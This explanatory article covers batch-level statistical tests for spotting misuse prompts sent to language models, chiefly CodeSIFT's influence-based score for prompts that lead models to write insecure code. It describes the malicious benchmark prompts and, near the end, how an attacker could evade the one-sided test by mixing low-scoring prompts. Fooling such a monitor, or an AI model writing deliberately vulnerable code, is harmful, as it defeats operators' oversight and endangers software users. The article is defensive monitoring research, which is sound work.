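# Statistical tests for whether a set of prompts makes a model behave differently from benign prompts

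## What a test on a batch of prompts does

Companies that run large language models use filters to catch prompts meant to misuse them, and most of these filters check one prompt or one exchange at a time. A batch test instead compares the model's behaviour on a batch of incoming prompts with its behaviour on a reference sample of prompts assumed to be benign. It flags the batch if the model's behaviour differs between the two by more than chance would plausibly produce. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

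Prompts are tested in batches because some misuse isn't visible in any single prompt. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells Claude, Anthropic's model, to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A filter that gives each interaction a single score is unlikely to distinguish the two, because the individual clicks are the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a similar problem with a prompt that "may seem benign on its own" and looks suspicious only when many coordinated accounts send variations of it in bulk. In one case, the operators also mixed such prompts with unrelated customer requests, which made the pattern harder to detect. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample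 test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, an abstract from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, cites work from the same year that found single-prompt defences insufficient and called for batch-level monitoring to supplement them.

Summarisation is another way to monitor in bulk. Sumers and colleagues had a language model summarise each interaction and then summarise hundreds of those summaries, so that human reviewers could read a report on one user's overall activity. A reviewer can act on such a report directly, but it comes without a p-value. A two-sample test provides a p-value and has a known error rate if its assumptions hold, but it usually explains much less.

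### From prompts to a decision

The tests differ a good deal in what they measure, but they share five steps.

1. The operator collects a reference sample of benign prompts. This sample defines normal behaviour, so the test needs no list of known attacks.
2. The operator computes a behaviour score for every prompt in both sets, by the same procedure. The score might be the length of the answer, whether the model refused, or a vector of the model's internal activations.
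3. A formula reduces all these scores to one number, the test statistic, which grows as the batch moves away from the reference. The difference between the two average scores is the simplest choice.
4. The operator works out how large the statistic tends to get when nothing is wrong, and sets a threshold accordingly.
5. If the statistic passes the threshold, the test flags the batch.

Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, followed this pattern for prompts that lead a model to write insecure code. Their influence score estimates how far the model's parameters would move if its own response received extra weight in training. Their statistic compares the average score in the batch, which they call the candidate set, with the average in the reference sample. They also applied the same test to the output of three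 ordinary code scanners, to see whether influence was a better signal than the scanners' warnings. They could make this comparison because the score and the test are separate. If the score is weak, a sound test still raises few false alarms but detects little.

Step 4 depends on the null hypothesis, the assumption that the batch is no different from the reference in the respect tested. Quinzan and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that the two average scores are equal. A stricter null hypothesis is that the two whole distributions of scores are equal, and a batch can satisfy the first while violating the second. For example, a batch might consist of a hundred near-copies of one prompt, all with scores close to the benign average. A test on averages would miss this batch, even though a hundred real users would not produce scores so close together. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration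 with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) mentions this kind of case, where outliers look unremarkable individually but vary too little as a group.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. The operator picks a significance level α in advance, such as 1%, and flags the batch if the p-value is at or below it. The probability of flagging a batch when the null hypothesis is true is the false positive rate, also called the type I error rate. A p-value is valid if, for every α, this rate is at most α. Whether the false positive rate matches the chosen level in practice depends on conditions that real traffic may break.

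### A permutation test by hand

A permutation test gets its p-value by reshuffling the data, and a small one can be done by hand. Suppose four reference prompts have scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a batch of two prompts has scores 6 and 7, where a higher score means less usual behaviour. The batch average is 6.5 and the reference average is 3.5, so the gap is 3. The test can be used to judge whether a gap that large is surprising.

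If the batch is no different from the reference, the labels "batch" and "reference" are arbitrary. Shuffling them leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged, a property called exchangeability. Any two of the six scores were then equally likely to end up as the batch, and there are 15 ways to choose two from six. Here are the averages that those 15 choices give:

| Average of the two scores chosen as the batch | Number of ways |
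|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 1 |

Only the actual choice gives an average as high as 6.5, so p = 1/15, or about 0.067. Comparing the gap between the batch and reference averages instead would give the same p, because the six scores have a fixed total and a higher batch average always means a lower reference average. If the batch had scored 5 and 7 and the reference 2, 3, 4 and 6, two of the 15 choices would have reached the observed average, and p would have been 2/15.

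This test is one-sided, so only high batch scores count against the null hypothesis. A batch with scores of 0 and 1 would get p = 1, however unusual those scores were. A two-sided version counts gaps in either direction. For the original numbers it gives p = 2/15, because choosing 2 and 3 produces an equally large gap in the other direction. Using a one-sided test means assuming that contaminated prompts push the score in a known direction.

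The p-value in this example cannot fall below 1/15, because there are only 15 ways to split six scores into a batch of two and a reference set of four. It would still be 1/15 if the two batch scores had been 600 and 700. The test therefore cannot reject at the 1% or 5% level. It can reject at the 10% level, but its false positive rate is then 1/15, or 6.7%, rather than 10%. The minimum p-value falls quickly with more data. Five prompts in each set allow 252 splits, and a batch of two needs at least 13 reference prompts, which give at least 105 splits, to get a p-value below 1%.

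At realistic sizes the trouble is the reverse. Two sets of 100 prompts allow about 9 × 10^58 splits, so a computer draws some thousands of reshuffles at random. A tempting shortcut is to report the share of these that reach the observed statistic, but that share can be exactly zero, which a full enumeration could never give because the actual arrangement is always among the possible ones. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that the shortcut often raises the false positive rate, and that it typically understates p-values by about one divided by the number of reshuffles. The usual repair is to count the real arrangement too. If b of B random reshuffles reach the observed statistic,

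p = (b + 1) / (B + 1),

so that 999 reshuffles without a single match give p = 0.001 and not 0.

### How well a test detects

A test that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero, so the operator also needs to know a test's power, the probability that it flags a contaminated batch. Power depends on the significance level, the size of the batch and of the reference sample, how strongly the bad prompts shift the score, and the contaminated fraction, which is the share of prompts in the batch that are not benign. A smaller contaminated fraction lowers power because the benign prompts dilute the signal. Quinzan and colleagues call this fraction the injection rate.

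A person answering the alarm probably wants to know the chance that a flagged batch is contaminated. Neither power nor the p-value gives this, because it also depends on how common contaminated batches are. For example, if 10 of 1,000 batches are contaminated, a test with a 1% false positive rate and 80% power would flag about 8 contaminated batches and 10 clean ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. If 100 were contaminated, the same test would flag about 80 contaminated batches and 9 clean ones, and about a tenth of its alarms would be false.

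Many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a significance level. For batch tests, it is the probability that a randomly drawn contaminated batch gets a more suspicious score than a randomly drawn clean one. If three contaminated batches have statistics of 3, 5 and 8, and three clean ones have 1, 2 and 4, the contaminated batch scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank clean batches as more suspicious than contaminated ones, as Quinzan and colleagues observed with two of their three code scanners in several settings.

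AUROC is convenient for comparing scores, but a test with a high AUROC can still be useless at a low false positive rate. Suppose 5% of clean batches are odd in some innocent way and get higher statistics than every contaminated batch, while the other 95% get lower statistics than every contaminated batch. The AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold that flags only 1% of clean batches must lie above all the contaminated ones, so the test has zero power there. So it helps when a paper also reports the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, uses the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate on batches of 128 data points as its main measure and AUROC as its second.

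An AUROC for batches is also not comparable with an AUROC for single prompts. Larger batches average out more noise, so the same behaviour score can have a mediocre AUROC on single prompts and a nearly perfect one on batches of a hundred. A batch AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and the fraction of prompts that are contaminated.

### Content, behaviour and harm

Three questions about a batch of prompts are easy to confuse: whether its content differs from that of the reference prompts, whether the model behaves differently on it, and whether that behaviour is harmful. Each can have a different answer. A batch written in French differs in content from an English reference sample, but the model may refuse, comply and make mistakes at the same rates on both. Around exam time, students may ask for more essays, so the model's answers get longer, which is a harmless change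 in behaviour. The click farm is a harder case because the model does the same thing for the fraudster as for the tester, and the harm comes from the purpose of the clicks.

A rejection by a batch test answers at most the second question, because it is only evidence that the chosen behaviour score has a different distribution on the batch. The score is computed from the model's response, so it may simply follow the subject of the prompt. If the reference sample contains only questions about sorting algorithms and the batch only questions about passwords, the scores might differ only because the topic changed. Quinzan and colleagues guarded against this by building their benchmark from equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts in the same two areas of programming. The label therefore can't be guessed from the area, though the prompts must still differ in wording and task. In deployment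 nobody balances the topics, and the operator has to choose a reference sample that resembles ordinary traffic.

Data can change detectably without harming a model's performance. This is clearest in work on predictive models, where harm can be measured simply as lost accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues took 14 datasets whose later data differ from the earlier data. They counted a change as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points, which made seven changes harmful and seven benign. One method they tried was a test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that uses the average similarity of points within and between samples. They set the test's threshold for 5% false alarms on unchanged data. The test flagged at least 91% of the batches in six of the seven harmful cases, but it also flagged every batch in five of the seven benign cases.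 In one of those five, a dataset on adult incomes, the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

The MMD test worked correctly there, because its null hypothesis was that the distributions were equal, and they were not. Nguyen and colleagues designed their own method to respond to harm instead. It did better overall but still raised an alarm on nearly every batch in two of the benign cases. They also prove that a monitor that uses the model's internal features without the correct answers cannot track harm perfectly, because accuracy depends only on how much of the data moves into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, while the features change wherever the data moves.

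*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) deals with this by changing the null hypothesis. The new null hypothesis is that the model's expected loss on the new data is no more than a chosen tolerance above its expected loss on the old data. Rejecting it means that performance has dropped by more than the operator was willing to accept. In one of the paper's illustrations, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the model still separates the two classes well, so such a test should not flag the shift. The test requires correct answers for at least part of the new data. For prompts to a language model, the equivalent would be having people or some trusted procedure judge a sample of the responses for harm. Tests that need only a benign reference sample avoid that labour, but they don't directly answer the third question.

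### Guilty prompts and endless streams

A test on a batch can give strong evidence that some of its prompts are contaminated without showing which ones. Identifying them is harder and sometimes impossible. Suppose 30 prompts in a batch of 100 are contaminated, and that contaminated prompts score on average one standard deviation above the benign mean. Suppose also that the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that a large reference sample has pinned down the benign mean. The batch average is then expected to be 0.3 standard deviations above the benign mean. The average of 100 scores has a standard error of 0.1, so the excess is three standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large in about one of every 700 benign batches. But flagging every prompt that scores more than one standard deviation above the benign mean would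 catch only about 15 of the 30 contaminated prompts, along with about 11 of the 70 benign ones.

Magnani and colleagues define an individual null hypothesis for each item in the batch, that the item comes from the reference distribution, and a global null hypothesis that all the individual ones are true. Rejecting the global hypothesis shows that at least one item is an outlier, meaning it doesn't come from the reference distribution, but not which one. They also provide a lower confidence bound on the number of outliers, such as "at least 40 of these, with 90% confidence", which doesn't identify them either. On simulated particle collisions, in test sets of 10,000 events, this collective approach was much more informative than a standard procedure that tries to identify outliers one by one. A similar bound could be useful for prompts, since an operator would probably respond differently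 to three bad prompts in a thousand than to three hundred. The test of Quinzan and colleagues gives a result only for the batch as a whole, and they name identifying individual prompts as a next step.

If an operator keeps rerunning a test designed for one fixed batch as new traffic arrives, the overall chance of a false alarm rises above the test's stated false positive rate. A test at the 1% level, applied to 100 separate clean batches, raises at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, if the results are independent. Repeated tests of one growing batch are not independent, but the chance of a false alarm still rises with every test. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that the obvious correction, a much stricter level for each test, makes the procedure too cautious because it does not account for how much successive tests have in common.

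Tests built for streams instead keep the probability of ever raising an alarm at or below the chosen level if the null hypothesis stays true. The operator can then check after every prompt and stop whenever the evidence suffices. Speed also matters, because an alarm that comes after a month of misuse is of little help. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) sets two goals for a monitor: to keep the type I error below the level the user has chosen and to shorten the average time until it correctly detects a harmful shift.

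## Scoring a prompt by its influence on the model's parameters

CodeSIFT, by Quinzan and colleagues, scores a prompt by how far the model's parameters would move if the model's own answers to that prompt got extra weight in training. It samples several answers to each prompt, estimates the size of the move for each answer without doing any training, and averages the sizes. The premise is that answers with the kind of security flaws an attacker wants are a small and unusual part of the training data, so they should move the parameters in directions that the data constrains only weakly.

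The estimate comes from an influence function, a tool from robust statistics that measures how much a fitted model depends on a single data point. Machine-learning researchers mostly use influence functions to trace a model's output back to the training examples behind it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters by combining the parameter shift that a training example would cause with the sensitivity of a particular output to the parameters. CodeSIFT uses only the size of the shift, so it requires access to the model's parameters but not a particular output to explain or a description of the attack.

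### Deriving the shift

Write θ for the list of all the model's parameters and J(θ) for its average loss on the training data. Training has ended at the values θ̂, which the derivation assumes minimise J. The loss on an answer a, written L(θ, a), is the sum over the answer's tokens of minus the log of the probability that the model gave each token. Giving the answer extra weight ε changes the training objective to

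J(θ) + ε L(θ, a).

Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise this new objective. The slope is zero at a minimum, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(θ(ε), a) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε to zero gives H · dθ/dε + g = 0. Here g is the gradient of the answer's loss at θ̂, meaning the list of its slopes in each parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ̂, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Solving for dθ/dε and multiplying by a small ε gives the shift:

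θ(ε) − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g.

The minus sign is there because the parameters move to lower the loss on the answer. The prompt's influence score is the length of this vector, averaged over the sampled answers. Quinzan and colleagues set ε to 0.001, but the choice doesn't affect the test, because ε scales every score in both sets equally.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the training loss has curvature 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. If an answer has gradient (1, 1), the inverse Hessian divides each component by the matching curvature, which gives (0.25, 4). The score is the length of this vector, 4.01, and nearly all of it comes from the second parameter, which the training data barely constrains. An answer with gradient (1, 0) would score 0.25 and one with gradient (0, 1) would score 4, although the two gradients are equally long.

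The weakly constrained directions are also the most sensitive to errors in the curvature. If an estimate put the second curvature at 0.05 instead of 0.25, that direction's contribution would rise from 4 to 20. The same error of 0.2 in the first curvature would raise the first direction's contribution only from 0.25 to 0.26.

### From the formula to something computable

The Hessian of a model with seven billion parameters has about 5 × 10^19 entries, so it is too large to store, let alone invert. CodeSIFT replaces it with something much smaller in several steps.

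The Hessian should be computed on the model's training data, which the developers of open-weight models usually don't disclose. Quinzan and colleagues estimate it from 100 samples of The Stack v2, a public collection of source code. This sample is so small that parameter directions the real training data constrains only through rare examples may look almost flat, and flat directions dominate the score. The models they tested were also trained further to follow instructions, and raw source code represents that training data poorly.

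They then replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but ignores the curvature of the network itself. Unlike the Hessian, this matrix never has negative curvature. For language models, it equals the Fisher information matrix, an average of products of gradients, if the tokens in the loss are drawn from the model's own predictions. CodeSIFT's formulas instead use the actual tokens of the code samples, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix. Grosse and colleagues describe this matrix as having less favourable properties.

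Even this matrix is too large, so CodeSIFT uses K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each weight matrix as a separate block and ignores interactions between blocks. CodeSIFT applies K-FAC only to the MLP projections, the large weight matrices that process each token's representation separately, and leaves out attention and embeddings. Grosse and colleagues did the same and acknowledged that this probably misses some influence. Within a block, K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. The curvature then factors into an input matrix A and an output matrix G, so the curvature of any direction is an input-side curvature times an output-side one. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs, the full block would have about 2 × 10^15 entries, but the two factors have 137 million in total.

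CodeSIFT simplifies further by keeping only the smaller factor, here the one with 16 million entries. Using only the input factor ignores differences in curvature on the output side. Suppose the curvatures are 4 and 0.25 on both the input and output sides. A direction that is flat on both sides has curvature 0.0625, so the full inverse would multiply its slope by 16. A direction that is flat on the input side but steep on the output side has curvature 1, so the full inverse would leave its slope unchanged. With only the input factor, both slopes are multiplied by 4.

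CodeSIFT also scales the gradients to length 1 before estimating the factors from them. This keeps a few samples with large gradients from dominating the curvature, but it gives every factor the same total curvature, regardless of the layer's actual total. The score therefore no longer estimates a parameter shift in any literal units.

Damping adds a constant to every curvature before the inversion, so that a curvature near zero doesn't produce an enormous score. Grosse and colleagues add a tenth of the average curvature. In the two-parameter example that is about 0.21, which cuts the second component from 4 to 2.2 and hardly changes the first. Quinzan and colleagues also use a multiple of the average curvature in their damping formula, but their appendix lists a base coefficient, a relative coefficient and a floor without explaining how the three combine. Because of the scaling, the average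 curvature in a factor is one divided by the factor's dimension, so it is below 0.001 when the dimension is above a thousand. The floor values they list are 0.001 and 0.01. If they added the floor directly, it would outweigh the average curvature, and the score would be close to the plain length of the gradient.

The score is an average over all the answers the model might give. CodeSIFT approximates it with 25 sampled answers per prompt, though five turned out to be enough. This is plausible because the test compares averages over many prompts, and extra answers reduce only the noise within each prompt. If scores vary as much between answers to one prompt as between prompts, going from 5 answers to 25 reduces the standard error of the batch average by only about 7%.

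Work on attribution partly shows how much accuracy these shortcuts lose. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the lost accuracy came from K-FAC's errors about how steep each direction is. A known correction, EK-FAC, reduces those errors but requires another pass over the data. CodeSIFT omits this correction, though the omission may matter less in language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on GPT-2-type models and saw no clear benefit from the correction. Neither study examined a version with only one factor.

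### Are influence functions too fragile to use?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining a network. They used a small dataset of flower measurements, for which they could compute the exact Hessian, so any mismatch did not come from approximations like K-FAC. The rank correlation between estimate and retraining was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 for one trained without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

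They also checked the size of the parameter shift, the quantity CodeSIFT uses. The estimated sizes were much further from the true ones without weight decay, and the rank correlation between them fell as networks got deeper, with a particularly large gap beyond five layers. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and, according to Hong and colleagues, attributed part of the effect to how the original study evaluated the estimates.

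Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that retraining is the wrong standard for judging influence estimates. A network retrained from scratch may reach a different minimum. Damping holds the estimated parameters near their current values, which retraining does not. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so part of the change from retraining comes from training for longer. Across their experiments, these three differences accounted for most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining, and errors in the calculation itself were much smaller.

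They proposed that influence functions instead approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For an answer with extra weight ε, this is the θ that minimises

(average change in predictions on the training data) + ε L(θ, a) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖².

The Bregman divergence measures the change in predictions. With the usual loss for language models, minimising it means training the new model to reproduce the old model's predictions. The last term is the damping, with strength λ. The PBRF is the result of fitting the answer slightly better while changing everything else as little as possible. It is well defined even if training stopped early.

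Bae and colleagues removed training images of handwritten digits one at a time and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three standards. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
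| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, down to 0.52 for LeNet. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss–Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF rather than an approximation. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) adds that the match holds only to first order in the extra weight, so it can fail when the weight is large. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC estimates correlated with the PBRF better than plain products of gradients did on a language model with 810 million parameters. They left open how well the PBRF captures the training effects that people care about.

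The reply answers the claim that influence functions measure nothing stable, but it supports CodeSIFT only indirectly. The formula that matches the PBRF uses the full Gauss–Newton matrix of the training data, whereas Quinzan and colleagues use one factor per layer, estimated from 100 scaled gradients. They report no comparison of this version with the PBRF.

Their interpretation of the score also looks doubtful. They write that it is large when the model can fit an answer only by departing from predictions it otherwise makes consistently. In the two-parameter example, lowering the answer's loss by a small amount d through the first parameter alone raises the training loss by 2d². Doing so through the second parameter alone raises it by only 0.125d², yet the second direction has the large score. A high score is therefore better evidence that the training data constrained the relevant parameters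 only weakly than that the answer contradicts the data. The premise about rare kinds of code could still hold, because rare code may well depend on weakly constrained parameters.

### Whether the error cancels

A detection score doesn't have to estimate anything accurately, since a sound test keeps its false positive rate even with a weak score. But a poor approximation can reduce the test's power and undermine the explanation of why it works. Quinzan and colleagues compared CodeSIFT only with code scanners, not with the same test on the length of the gradient alone, so their results don't show whether the Hessian improves detection.

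They make a stronger claim, that systematic approximation error "cancels" because the same approximation applies to every prompt in both sets. Some errors do cancel. An error that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the difference in averages, and one that doubles every score doubles both that difference and the noise, so the test statistic stays the same. But the same procedure can make different errors on different prompts. Suppose benign answers have gradient (1, 0) and malicious ones (0, 1), with true scores of 0.25 and 4. An approximation that treats both curvatures as 1 gives every answer a score of 1. It overstates the benign scores by 0.75 and understates the malicious ones by 3, so the test can't detect a difference between the two sets.

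Errors cancel on average if the batch and the reference come from the same distribution, which is enough to keep the false positive rate accurate. They need not cancel if the batch is contaminated, or if it is benign but about different things. Quinzan and colleagues accept that error correlated with the label, benign or malicious, would be a problem, but they take their accurate false positive rates and consistent detection across three models as signs that there is none. The false positive rates can't show this, because they come from batches without malicious prompts, where such a correlation can't appear. Consistent detection can't show it either, because an error that raised the scores of malicious prompts would improve detection on the benchmark.

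### Answer length and uncertainty

Answer length could produce such a correlation. CodeSIFT's loss is a sum over tokens, so its gradient is also a sum, with more terms for longer answers. Grosse and colleagues work out two simple cases for an answer of T tokens. If the tokens' gradients are independent, the average squared norm of the total gradient grows in proportion to T, and if they are identical, it grows in proportion to T². The score is the unsquared norm, so it would grow with √T in the first case and T in the second. An answer of 400 tokens would then score two to four times as high as one of 100 tokens, even if nothing else about it was unusual.

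The lower figure, √T, is more likely if CodeSIFT samples from the model's unmodified predictions, because the gradient of each new token's loss then averages to zero given the text so far, which makes the terms uncorrelated. Even √T growth could trigger the test. Suppose benign scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the batch and the reference have 100 prompts each. If the batch's answers are 21% longer, its scores rise by 10%, or 10 points. That is 3.5 standard errors, above the threshold of about 2.3 for a one-sided test at the 1% level.

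Quinzan and colleagues don't control for answer length. They scale gradients to unit norm when estimating the curvature but not when scoring answers, and they report neither answer lengths nor results for a test that uses only length. Their benchmark balances the areas of programming, but this doesn't guarantee that benign and malicious prompts get equally long answers. It is unknown whether answer length helped or hurt CodeSIFT on this benchmark. Insecure code might be shorter because it leaves out a check, which would lower the scores and cause a test that flags only high scores to miss contamination. It might also be longer if the malicious tasks are more complicated.

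The model's uncertainty could also affect the score. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit has a magnitude of only 0.01, compared with 0.5 at a probability of 0.5. Open-ended tasks, where many continuations are plausible, should therefore get higher scores than routine ones. An insecure answer that the model writes with near certainty would get a low score. This is a problem for a method meant to catch abnormal answers, because the model generates the answers itself and so tends to produce ones to which it assigns high probability.

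A simple check would be to run the same batch test on answer length and on average token probability, and see whether influence detects anything they miss. Dividing the loss by the number of tokens would overcorrect under √T growth, with a 400-token answer scoring half as much as a 100-token one. Scaling each answer's gradient to length 1 before applying the inverse curvature might work better, because gradients of (1, 1) and (2, 2) would get the same score. CodeSIFT's score would then depend only on the direction in which an answer pulls the parameters, which is what the premise about rare code concerns. Sindlinger and colleagues also normalise their influence scores, to stop unusually large gradients from dominating.

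## CodeSIFT: testing batches of code-generation prompts

CodeSIFT flags a batch if its average influence score is significantly higher than the average in the reference sample. Quinzan and colleagues compare the two averages with a one-sided Welch's t-test at the 1% level. They evaluated the method with three small open-weight models on 800 prompts they had written, half of them malicious.

### Welch's t-test

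Welch's t-test divides the difference between two averages by an estimate of its standard error. Suppose the batch has n_B prompts whose scores have average x̄_B and standard deviation s_B, and write n_R, x̄_R and s_R for the reference sample. The statistic is

t = (x̄_B − x̄_R) / √(s_B²/n_B + s_R²/n_R).

To get a p-value, the operator compares t with Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve. How heavy they are depends on a number called the degrees of freedom, which is small when there is little data. Nagananda and Kim (2026), in *A Laplace equation approach to the Behrens–Fisher problem*, give the usual approximation for Welch's test:

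ν = (s_B²/n_B + s_R²/n_R)² / [s_B⁴/(n_B²(n_B − 1)) + s_R⁴/(n_R²(n_R − 1))].

For example, suppose 400 reference prompts have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Half the prompts in a batch of 30 are malicious, and these average 140 with the same standard deviation. The batch average is about 120. The benign and malicious prompts each have a variance of 400, and the gap between their averages raises the variance of the whole batch to 400 + ½ × ½ × 40² = 800. The standard error is √(800/30 + 400/400), or about 5.3, so t is about 3.8. With about 31 degrees of freedom, the 1% threshold is 2.45, so the test flags the batch.

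Student's original t-test pools the two variances into a single estimate. Quinzan and colleagues chose Welch's version because the two sets need not have the same variance, particularly when the batch mixes benign and malicious prompts. Pooling would do no harm in the example, because the reference prompts would dominate the pooled estimate and lower the standard error to 3.9, making the test more likely to flag a batch that it should flag.

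Pooling does cause extra false alarms when a benign batch has an ordinary average but a wider spread, perhaps because its users have more varied tasks. With the example's sizes and spreads but equal averages, a pooled test at the 1% level would flag about 4% of such batches, while Welch's test would flag close to 1%. Welch's test is therefore the right choice, mainly because it flags fewer benign batches by mistake.

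Welch's test is still an approximation. *Tail approximations for the Student t-, F-, and Welch statistics* (2014) says that it "performs poorly in the tail area", which is a bigger concern at the 1% level than at 5%. Influence scores are also probably skewed, because they can't fall below zero and a few may be very large. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide for researchers with skewed data, says the false positive rate of Welch's test on such data can be much higher than the chosen level.

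Large samples reduce the problem. In simulations with 1,000 people in each group, *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* found that t-tests at the 5% level rejected between 4.4% and 5.7% of the time on strongly skewed data whose spreads differed by up to 25%. CodeSIFT's batches can be as small as 20 or 30 prompts, so this result doesn't show that the t-test is reliable for them. If the batch is much smaller than the reference sample, skew towards high scores would probably make CodeSIFT raise fewer false alarms than the test's nominal rate, because a few very high scores raise the batch's standard deviation along with its average, which keeps t low. An operator worried about this can get the p-value by reshuffling the labels instead.

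A one-sided test misses malicious prompts that lower the average score, however many there are. It also misses prompts whose effects on the average cancel out. Suppose an attacker sends ten malicious prompts that average 140 and ten trivial ones that average 60. If the other 80 prompts in the batch average 100, the batch average stays at 100. If scores within each group have a variance of 400, the batch variance rises from 400 to 720, so a test that also compared spreads could detect the change. The attacker would need some idea of which prompts get low scores, but might guess this if short, predictable answers score low. Quinzan and colleagues report no experiment with an attacker who tries to evade the test.

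### The benchmark

Existing benchmarks mostly measure how often a model writes insecure code in response to ordinary requests. They lack a benign set for comparison, so Quinzan and colleagues wrote 400 malicious and 400 benign records, all in Python. Each record has an instruction and a code skeleton with a marked gap for the model to fill.

Half of each pool belongs to AuthSec, which covers authentication, authorisation and session security, and half to InfraCloud, which covers infrastructure, cloud services and network protocols. One kind of malicious record in AuthSec leads the model to write code that verifies login tokens incorrectly. One kind in InfraCloud leads it to write a server that an attacker can trick into fetching internal addresses. The surrounding task only implies the weakness, and the marker in the gap doesn't name it. The wording of the markers rotates the same way in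 both pools, so it gives no clue to the label.

The CodeSIFT researchers had several code models complete the malicious records and confirmed that the intended weakness appeared. They don't report checking that the benign records lead to secure code, and ordinary prompts often produce insecure code. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) gave three coding models a set of tasks with separate tests for function and security. In Python, 76% to 88% of the answers worked, depending on the model, but only 39% to 56% both worked and were secure. Changing a single character in a prompt sometimes turned a secure answer into a vulnerable one. If many of CodeSIFT's benign prompts also produce insecure code, a score that tracked only insecurity would have trouble separating them from the malicious prompts.

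The two pools may also match less closely in subject than their equal counts suggest. The description of the benign pool lists three families of tasks. Authentication utilities and infrastructure code correspond to the malicious domains, but utilities for parsing, transforming and collecting data have no obvious counterpart among the malicious records. If so, a score that was merely lower on simple data handling would help separate the pools.

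The three models were Granite-3B-Code-Instruct from IBM, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, all small models from 2023 and 2024. For comparison, Quinzan and colleagues ran three static-analysis tools, which inspect code without executing it, on the models' answers:

- Bandit looks for common misuse in Python code, such as weak cryptography or passwords written into the source.
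- Semgrep matches code against rules, here public rule sets for Python web applications.
- A taint tracker that they wrote themselves follows data from a web request to a dangerous operation, such as running a database query.

Each tool marks an answer as suspicious or not, and the t-test used these marks instead of the influence score. The researchers did not tune any tool to the weaknesses in the benchmark, because CodeSIFT also works without advance information about them.

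### Detection results

On AuthSec, CodeSIFT's AUROC was roughly 0.6 to 0.85 when the malicious fraction of the batch was at its lowest, though the text doesn't give that fraction as a number. The AUROC rose to nearly 1.0 once 40% to 50% of the batch was malicious. On InfraCloud it rose more gradually and peaked between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the model. The abstract gives the method's best AUROC as 0.98, which matches the InfraCloud peak but is lower than the best AuthSec result.

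Quinzan and colleagues' table gives little support to their suggestion that InfraCloud is harder because it covers a broader and more varied set of weaknesses. The table divides InfraCloud into 17 classes and AuthSec into 16, and the largest class has 26 records in one and 23 in the other. The classes within InfraCloud might still differ more from one another, but the counts don't show this.

Larger batches were easier to classify, as expected for a test on averages. With the contaminated fraction held fixed, 20 to 30 prompts were enough for a nearly perfect AUROC on AuthSec. The number of sampled answers had little effect, so an operator could sample five per prompt instead of 25, which would reduce the gradients computed for a batch of 100 prompts from 2,500 to 500. Measuring the size of the parameter shift by the sum of the absolute changes instead of Euclidean length also made almost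 no difference.

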